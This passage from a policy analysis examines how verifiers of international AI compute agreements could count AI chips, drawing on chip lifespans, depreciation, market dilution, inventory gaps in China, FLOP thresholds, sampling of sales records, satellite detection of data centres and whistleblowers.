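Tom's Hardware reported a far shorter life of one to three years, based on a quotation attributed to an unnamed specialist at Google's parent company, whose identity it couldn't verify. If GPUs failed at a steady rate and half were dead after two years, the Llama 3 run should have lost about 800 in 54 days. It had only 246 GPU problems of any kind. Failures could still cluster later in a chip's life, but Google's practice doesn't suggest it expects this. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said in late 2025 that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully used. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) assumes a six-year life for TPUs when calculating carbon emissions, and says that Google repairs defective units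 after removing them.

| Evidence | Yearly loss of chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 run, 54 days | Below 10% | Counts GPU problems, including ones that a reset fixes |
| Later Meta runs | Below 3–9% | Same |
| Titan, nearly seven years | 4–11% | Faulty boards; many GPUs removed early |
| Academic cluster, six years | Below 4% | Anonymous claim |
| Second-hand V100s, one year | 0.8% | One failure; weak chips rejected first |

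A reasonable central estimate is that 5 per cent of deployed chips are lost each year, a survival rate of 0.95. Survival rates from 0.90 to 0.98 would also fit the evidence.

Lifespan is most uncertain for the chips that now make up most of the stock. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in volume only in late 2022, so nobody has six years of data on it. It also draws more power than older chips and has memory errors 3.2 times as often as the A100, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). If those errors use up the spare memory rows faster, the H100 may not last as long as the V100.

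### When a working chip isn't worth its electricity

Data centres usually replace chips long before most of them fail. Del Sozzo, Fleming and Flamm (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubles every 1.43 years, while their power consumption doubles only every 15 years. Performance per watt therefore doubles about every 1.6 years:

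doubling time = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ 1.43 − 1 ÷ 15) ≈ 1.6 years

A new chip does about nine times as much work as a five-year-old one for the same electricity. Jouppi and colleagues report similar progress at Google, with a roughly 30-fold gain in performance per watt between its 2017 and 2025 TPUs, although they compare 16-bit arithmetic on the old chip with 8-bit on the new one. They add that performance per watt now matters more to data-centre operators than performance per dollar, because electricity for new sites is hard to get.

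An operator with spare power should keep an old chip as long as its output is worth more than its electricity and upkeep. When power is limited, replacing the chip can make sense sooner, because it uses electricity that a newer chip could use to earn several times as much. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that a chip can become uneconomical in this way while it still works.

Even V100s can still earn enough to cover their electricity. Cao and colleagues calculate that at American electricity prices, their V100s use about 20 cents of electricity to process a million tokens (short pieces of text) with a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with about one cent for the H100. A commercial provider charges 88 cents for the same work. However, a company with limited power would earn far more from H100s.

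Rental demand for old chips has been strong too. CoreWeave's chief executive said in November 2025 that customers had booked all of its A100s, a 2020 design, and that a new customer had rented a batch of H100s at 95 per cent of the original price. He had an interest in saying so, but cloud companies' retirement dates also suggest that chips stay in service for years. Microsoft retired its main V100 servers in September 2025, more than seven years after it introduced them.

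Training the largest models is more demanding, and chips drop out of it sooner. Epoch AI measured how long after release each chip design was still being used to train any of the ten largest models of the time. The five designs from the V100 onward that had dropped out did so a median of 3.9 years after release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Developers used one design for a notable but smaller model 6.5 years after the chip's release. Developers stopped choosing these chips at a time when they could buy faster ones, so the chips may have been able to do the work for longer than these figures suggest.

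Data centres may sell the chips they retire. Cao and colleagues write that data centres typically replace GPUs after about three years and that millions reach the second-hand market in each cycle. By March 2026, a V100 that had cost $10,000 at launch was selling for $60, and a 40 GB A100 had fallen from $12,000 to $1,900. These chips leave their first owner's records but remain in the world's stock, so a verifier shouldn't subtract them from the total.

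### The dispute over depreciation

In their accounts, companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it. A $30,000 accelerator costs $5,000 a year on a six-year schedule and $10,000 a year on a three-year one, so a longer schedule raises reported profits in the early years.

Amazon was the first of the three largest cloud companies to lengthen its depreciation schedule, according to SiliconANGLE, and by 2023 all three used six years. They did so before they began spending heavily on AI chips. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry called such schedules "one of the most common frauds in the modern era", Fortune (2025) reported. The cloud companies assume a useful life of four to six years, while critics expect two to three, according to The Chip Letter's summary of reporting by The Economist.

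Burry's charge is about whether old chips will earn enough to justify their book value, so he could be right even if every chip ran for ten years. Amazon and Meta were buying similar Nvidia chips, but in early 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. A verifier who treated a three-year depreciation schedule as a chip's lifetime would stop counting hardware that could keep running for years.

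### Parts, software and power

Keeping deployed chips working takes repairs, which an agreement could make harder. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that 2 to 5 per cent of its hardware failed each month, with many cases needing repair by the supplier. At that rate, 22 to 46 per cent of the hardware would be out of service after a year without repairs. This range is pessimistic for AI chips because it includes failures of other server parts, but it shows how much a low loss rate can depend on the supplier's help.

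The V100 cluster suggests that owners could replace some of that help. Seven of its eight failed parts were ordinary processors and network cards, which wouldn't become scarce if AI chip production stopped. Owners can also take working parts from broken servers. The accelerator is much harder to repair because its memory and logic share one package. Once its spare memory rows run out, owners usually have to replace the accelerator.

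Old software doesn't stop working when a manufacturer ends support, but it gradually becomes outdated. Nvidia dropped the V100 from version 13 of CUDA, its programming software, in 2025. Cao and colleagues had to write their own program to run large models efficiently on V100s, because standard tools are designed for the fast links of newer chips. A state could have the resources to do this. Google has an easier task because the basic design of its TPUs has changed little since 2017 and software written for one generation largely works on the next.

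Even with special software, surviving chips can do much less than their rated speed suggests. By rated speed, the 128 V100s equal 16 H100s. When running an 8-billion-parameter model, they processed about as much text as eight H100s. With a 70-billion-parameter model, they processed less than one-eighth as much as a group of eight H100s would. Each V100 has only 16 GB of memory, so the program had to spread the large model across many of them. A verifier who counts old chips in H100-equivalents will therefore often overstate their usefulness for large models.

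Power is less of a limit because a country already running its chips has enough electricity for them and doesn't need more as they age.

### Dilution in a growing market

The share of old chips in the world's computing power depends on how many survive and how fast the total grows. Let *s* be the share of old chips that survives each year and *G* the factor by which the total stock grows. After *t* years, old chips have shrunk to *s*^t of their original amount while the total has grown to *G*^t, so:

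old chips' share of the total = (s ÷ G)^t

With *s* at 0.95, the share falls quickly for any recent estimate of growth:

| Yearly growth of the total | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (hypothetical slowdown) | 63% | 40% | 25% |
| 2.3 times (Nvidia chips, 2019 to 2024) | 41% | 17% | 7% |
| 2.6 times (latest measurement) | 37% | 13% | 5% |
| 3 times (all chips, 2025) | 32% | 10% | 3% |
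| 4 times (assumed) | 24% | 6% | 1% |

The 2.6 figure is Epoch AI's recent measure of growth in the world's 8-bit computing power. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that Nvidia's installed computing power doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 to October 2024, or 2.3-fold growth a year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how long limits on AI would last, assumes a doubling every six months.

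In this formula, old chips' share depends almost entirely on how fast the market grows. At the latest measured growth rate, their share after three years would be 5.7 per cent if none failed and 3 per cent if a fifth failed every year. An error in the survival rate therefore hardly matters as long as the market keeps growing this fast.

However, the stock of old hardware shrinks slowly. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 17 million would still work three years later. Dilution helps a verifier who wants to know which country has the most compute, because an error in the baseline becomes small relative to the new supply. It helps much less with enforcing a fixed limit on the size of a training run, because a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would still have about 86,000 working chips after three years, no matter how many new chips existed elsewhere.

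### What changes under a freeze

If an agreement stops production everywhere, nothing dilutes the old stock, and the total shrinks only as chips fail:

| Yearly survival | Still working after 5 years | After 10 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 90% | 82% | 34 years |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 14 years |
| 0.90 | 59% | 35% | 7 years |
| 0.70 (as in *GATE*) | 17% | 3% | 2 years |

The later figures assume that chips fail at the same rate throughout their lives. The evidence covers only about seven years, and wear could raise the rate after that. Owners could slow the losses by running their chips cooler, as Titan's best-cooled GPUs suggest.

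The error in the verifier's first inventory would no longer fade either. If holders failed to declare a million H100-equivalents at the start, about 770,000 would still work after five years, and their share of the total would be unchanged. That share could even grow, because chips in storage should wear out more slowly than chips in constant use. If the hidden chips lost 2 per cent a year and the declared ones 10 per cent, the ratio of hidden to declared chips after five years would be about one and a half times its starting value.

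A production cap falls between these cases. If chipmakers added as much computing power each year as they did in 2025, old chips would still make up about 20 per cent of the total after five years, compared with less than 1 per cent at the latest measured growth rate.

Better algorithms make the old stock more important still, because they let the same chips train more capable models. If better methods multiply what a given amount of compute can achieve by *A* each year:

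effective power of the old stock = (s × A)^t

With *s* at 0.95, an algorithmic gain of just over 5 per cent a year would offset all the failures, and published estimates are far higher. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies on an estimate of threefold progress a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of sixfold, but its own cautious forecast is tenfold growth overall, with training compute growing about fourfold, which leaves only about 2.5-fold for algorithms. After five years, the surviving chips would be about 76 times as effective as the whole original stock at the 2.5-fold rate, 190 times at the threefold rate and 6,000 times at the sixfold rate.

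The largest of these numbers are unreliable forecasts for a freeze, because the estimates come from years in which researchers had more compute every year. Some new methods may work well only on larger clusters, and others rely on low-precision arithmetic that older chips lack. A freeze could also slow research by limiting experiments, though perhaps not by much. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, which implies that cutting it to a quarter would halve the pace. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification.

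Premise 6 is therefore sound for estimating shares of world compute while the stock more than doubles each year. It is unsafe to rely on for a fixed compute threshold, and it fails if production halts. A verifier would then have to spend at least ten years tracking the chips that existed when the halt began.

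## How much compute the gaps add up to, and what other checks can cover

Suppose inspectors had begun counting on 1 January 2026 at every fab, memory plant and packaging line that would let them in. By the end of the year they would know how many accelerators Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD had made, and they would know roughly, from sales records, who had bought most of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold earlier. Some of the remaining hardware would be "uninspected", meaning that the inspectors know roughly how much there is but can't check it. The rest would be "unseen", meaning that no record available to them shows who has it or that it is being used for AI.

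| Gap at the end of 2026 | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Confidence | Direction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips lawfully held in China at the end of 2025 | 1.1 million | 0.8–1.6 million | Fair | Shrinks about 5% a year | Uninspected |
| China's own production in 2026 | 1.1 million | 0.8–1.6 million | Fair | Grows | Uninspected |
| Chips with no publicly known owner, including smuggled ones | 1 million | 0.3–1.9 million | Low | Shrinks as chips fail, grows with smuggling | Mostly unseen |
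| Gaming cards that one buyer might collect | 90,000 | 0–170,000 | Low | Grows with sales | Unseen |
| Stored dies and memory not yet in any chip | 0 | 0–200,000 | Low | Shrinks as Huawei uses them | Unseen |
| Accelerators from 12–28 nm fabs | 0 | 0–100,000 | Very low | Could grow after a freeze | Uninspected |
| Output of a secret fab | 0 | 0–100,000 | Very low | Would grow every year | Unseen |
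| Total | 3.3 million | 1.9–5.7 million | Low | | |

If the world's stock of AI compute grew 2.6-fold in 2026, the latest measured rate, it would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The gaps would then make up about 6 per cent of the stock, or between 4 and 11 per cent if all the errors were in the same direction. About two-thirds of the central estimate is uninspected Chinese hardware. Better search methods would do little to reduce that part, because inspectors lack access to it.

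The low figure for Chinese production comes from an early plan. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei aimed to make 600,000 Ascend 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies in total. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 chips, or roughly 570,000 H100-equivalents. Other Chinese designers would add about 220,000 H100-equivalents. The high figure assumes that Huawei gets more Chinese HBM and that its competitors make stronger chips. Tom's Hardware reports that one competitor, Cambricon, aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026, but reaching that target depended on its foundry's capacity and yields.

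The zeros mean that nobody has shown that such hardware exists, and the limits of 100,000 beside two of them are assumptions. A 12 nm fleet equal to 100,000 H100s could draw 237 megawatts, so a much larger one would be hard to hide.

The table also assumes that every known owner outside China declares all its chips. If these owners left out 1 per cent of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that researchers have traced to companies, the gap would grow by 157,000 H100-equivalents. Accelerators sold before 2022 would add more. Nobody has published a good count of them, but every million V100s still working would add about 126,000 H100-equivalents.

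### Counting each chip once

Adding up all the separate estimates, including those for stored dies and smuggled chips, would give nearly 4.7 million H100-equivalents, about 40 per cent too many.

The dies that Huawei stored before controls took effect could make 590,000 to 770,000 H100-equivalents, but most of them are already in finished chips. The Decoder calls Huawei's shipment figures misleading because stored dies from TSMC supplied much of its production in 2024 and 2025. The Ascends that Huawei made from late 2024 to the end of 2025 equal about 600,000 H100s. Together with about 400,000 H100-equivalents of official Nvidia sales, they make up nearly all of the 1.12 million held lawfully in China. The 910Cs that Huawei built from its remaining stocks in 2026 count toward that year's production.

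A tally can also count smuggled chips twice. The median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips is already part of the million chips with no known owner, because those chips have no public owner as a result of smugglers buying them. Scher and colleagues give a similar range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s smuggled into China. A verifier estimating China's total should add the smuggled chips to China's lawful holdings and subtract them from the count of unattributed chips.

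### From chips to training runs

Proposed agreements limit training runs, so the gaps have to be converted into operations. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Large training runs commonly achieve about 40 per cent of the peak, which gives:

operations per year = 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 1.25 × 10²²

Koopmanschap and Barten found numerical limits in four of the eight proposals they compare. The draft by Scher and colleagues has the lowest. The other three are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

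| Size of run (operations) | Limit at this level | H100-equivalents needed for a year | Time needed by 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | Scher and colleagues ban larger retraining of existing models | 8 | 7 hours |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues ban larger training runs | 80 | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues ban larger runs; Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre require a licence | 800 | 1 month |
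| 10²⁷ | Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre ban larger runs | 80,000 | 8 years |

Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. Outside estimates for one of the largest runs, xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, are about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, half the highest limit in the table.

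A hidden stock of 10,000 H100-equivalents would therefore exceed a limit of 10²⁴ within days but take years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷. If a verifier found 99 per cent of the million chips with no known owner, 10,000 would still be missing. It could accept that remainder and keep looking under the higher limit, but under the lower one it would have to find all but a few dozen chips.

The gap as a whole could still be harmful even if the limit is high. If one actor controlled all the ownerless chips, it could complete about 12 training runs of 10²⁷ operations each in a year. Research on training one model across many small sites is also advancing, so a verifier can't assume that all the chips for a large run would be in one place.

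The ban on large retraining runs is the hardest limit to verify by counting hardware, because one ordinary server with eight H100s could reach 10²³ operations in a year.

Two proposals also limit how fast a cluster may calculate. *A Narrow Path* bans clusters above 10¹⁹ operations per second, the peak of about 10,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, and Aguirre sets the limit ten times higher. At 40 per cent utilisation, the largest cluster allowed by *A Narrow Path* would take eight years to reach 10²⁷ operations, so its speed limit is much stricter in practice than its limit on total operations. Aguirre's largest permitted cluster would reach 10²⁷ operations in less than ten months.

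The conversion depends on numerical precision. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second because it counts 8-bit operations. The draft by Scher and colleagues also assumes 8-bit arithmetic, and 50 per cent utilisation. On those assumptions, each chip does 2.5 times as many operations a year, and only 32 H100s are needed to reach 10²⁴ operations in a year. If an agreement doesn't specify the precision, its members could disagree by a factor of two about how much compute a chip provides.

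Better algorithms make a fixed gap more dangerous over time. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in a little over four years. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need eight years to train that model today, but only a month by then. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold on its own. A jump of that size could leave the verifier little time to lower its limits.

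### What records can add

Counts at HBM and packaging plants can catch most accelerators from older fabs, but they miss chips that use ordinary memory, as Huawei's Ascend 950PR appears to. Records of chipmaking equipment help forecast how fast a closed fab could expand, but they reveal little about how many AI chips it makes today.

Customs records could show chips moving between countries. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a sudden rise in a region's chip imports, well beyond what its declared data centres need, could alert a verifier. It cites Blue Lantern, an American programme that checks arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. Customs data would help with the ownerless chips, many of which crossed a border, but would not cover accelerators that a country makes for itself. Banks could also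 report unusual purchases of AI hardware.

Sales records offer the best chance of shrinking the ownerless million. Scher and colleagues want chipmakers, server companies and distributors to hand over several years of them. National authorities would see the full records, while international inspectors might only check samples. To have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip, inspectors would need a random sample of about this size:

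chips to check ≈ 3 ÷ share of chips missing

If 100,000 chips were missing from a list of 20 million, inspectors would have to check about 600 to detect the problem. They would have to check 75,000 if 800 were missing, and 750,000 if 80 were missing. Sampling therefore takes little work for a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP but is nearly useless for one of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Honest mistakes are another limit. If owners lost track of one chip in a thousand, 20,000 chips would be missing from that list without anyone cheating, which is 250 times as many as a run of 10²⁴ operations needs to finish in a year. An inspector who found that a chip was missing would still have to learn whether somebody had hidden it, scrapped it or typed the wrong serial number.

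The draft agreement gives its members 120 days to locate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a declared facility. Its appendix, however, has a slower schedule for the smallest clusters:

| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Date by which authorities should have it under monitoring | Time the cluster needs to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
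| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 731 days |

The dates closely match how long an undeclared cluster would need to break the main training limit under the draft's assumptions. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but it leaves almost no spare time if a search runs late. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need less than three hours, so it could break the limit before inspectors arrived on the first day. The drafters expect the early stages to cover most of the world's chips because a few large facilities hold most of them. To encourage small owners to come forward, they also suggest that governments buy their chips or offer them cheap electricity in monitored data centres.

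### Finding data centres

Searching for data centre buildings requires no chip records, so it could in principle reveal hardware from any of the gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are much less reliable below that size.

They attribute the change to cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a small building with that much cooling would look unusual from above. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the air-cooled units found on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container whose cooling looks like ordinary air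 conditioning.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), an open research project that found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample. It missed all four smaller ones, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four facilities are too few to show where detection begins to fail, and the sample had none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

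Scher and colleagues reach a similar view, though it is their judgement and they give no test results. They think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be difficult to find.

The 10,000 figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if somebody is, a verifier can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They call this part of their analysis under-investigated. A cluster of 80,000 H100-equivalents, which is within that range, could reach a limit of 10²⁷ in a year.

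Converting megawatts into chips adds another uncertainty. Epoch AI says a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, which would mean only about 7,000 H100s at a 10-megawatt site. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same site could hold the equivalent of many more H100s. If performance per watt keeps doubling every 1.6 years, as it has recently, the compute that fits below 10 megawatts would nearly quadruple in three years. That growth would stop if an agreement froze chip production, since existing chips don't become more efficient.

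Electricity records can narrow the search but not complete it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and the true number is probably higher. Inspectors could visit that many, but there are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, about what 100 H100s need, and the United States alone has millions of ordinary commercial customers with comparable loads. Sensors that detect vibration or noise from cooling equipment have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a country.

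### People who know about a hidden site

Whistleblowers and interviews can reveal hardware that has left no useful record. Baker and colleagues consider both relatively simple and well tested in other fields, unlike most technical methods of verifying AI. Wasil and colleagues give the example of the US securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their reports. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million.

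An employee of a secret state project faces far greater danger than a bank employee and may have no safe way to contact anyone. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular interviews in person, so that a worker doesn't have to make the first move. Baker and colleagues say that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. If every participant independently had the same chance of reporting it in a given year, then:

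chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − chance per person)^(number of people)

If each participant had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, a figure invented for illustration, a project with 200 participants would have an 87 per cent chance of being reported at least once that year. A project with 20 participants would have an 18 per cent chance. This calculation assumes that each person's chance is independent of the others'. In reality it isn't, because a government can choose people it trusts and the same fear can silence all of them. But the calculation shows why a large project is more likely to leak than a small one.

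Intelligence services can combine such reports with satellite images, purchases and intercepted messages without the other country's permission. But Baker and colleagues point out that other members of an agreement would find this evidence hard to check. Intercepted data traffic is also of limited use, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect only a weak signal from the traffic that leaves it.

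### Which check should carry verification?

Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips, with searches for data centres as a supplement. They would locate each chip once, either at the fab or through declarations and inspections, and then monitor it continuously.

The plan works well for new chips from TSMC, so those chips aren't among the gaps. For the million chips with no known owner, it depends entirely on the first inventory, because continuous monitoring of a chip can't begin until someone finds it. For China's own production, it depends on inspectors getting into the plants. Scher and Thiergart accept that a verifier should monitor both chips and data centres, so their position is mostly about which of the two to trust more.

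Koopmanschap and Barten agree that production is easier to control, and they identify hidden existing capacity as the weakest point. The estimates support them if China opens its fabs, because most of the unseen compute would then be in chips that already exist.

If China's fabs stay closed to inspectors, their 2026 output alone would roughly equal the million H100-equivalents with no known owner, and each later year would add more. In the optimistic forecast, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, far more than all the 2026 gaps combined. Koopmanschap and Barten would halt production at any fab that inspectors can't monitor, but their analysis doesn't cover sovereignty or how the United States and China would check each other. Their ranking is convincing as a technical judgement, but it overrates production controls under present conditions, since closed fabs already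 supply a third of the estimated gap each year.

Baker and colleagues doubt that verification should rely on any one method. They propose six largely independent layers: security features in chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They argue that each full layer could verify compliance by itself, and that together the layers would make up for one another's failures. They also say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested under attack.

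The six layers offer less protection against undeclared chips than their number suggests. Nobody can attach a traffic reader or a power sensor to a chip that nobody has found, and most existing chips lack the security features of the first layer. Finding undeclared chips depends largely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten rely on them heavily at the scale of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Much of this disagreement arises because Baker and colleagues assume states determined to hide a violation.

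Independence between detection methods is also harder to achieve than it looks. If three methods each had a 50% chance of finding a site and failed independently, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But a small site has fewer employees, uses less power and needs fewer purchases, which lowers the chance of detection for all three methods at once. Combining methods therefore improves the chance of finding a large project much more than the chance of finding a small one.

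Baker and colleagues restrict their claims to violations that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. At 40 per cent utilisation, 3,000 H100s running for three months perform about 10²⁵ operations. Their approach therefore suits limits of 10²⁵ operations and above, and they do not claim that it works for a limit of 10²⁴.

The best mix of checks depends on the compute limit. To enforce a limit of 10²⁷, a verifier could rely mainly on sales records and searches for large data centres, and use intelligence to look for hidden ones. At 10²⁵, the verifier would need informants and audits of individual chips, because satellites can't reliably find a site with 800 H100s. At 10²⁴, the relevant clusters are so small that none of these methods could give much assurance against a determined state. Scher and colleagues still prefer the low limit because nobody can predict what size of model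 will be dangerous, and they accept that small clusters will be hard to find.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider detection the weakest point, but they don't conclude that most research should go there, because progress may be easier elsewhere. Preserving sales and shipping records, for example, requires no new technology, and companies could start before any government agrees to a limit. Once a reseller has closed or deleted its files, inspectors may be unable to trace where its chips went.
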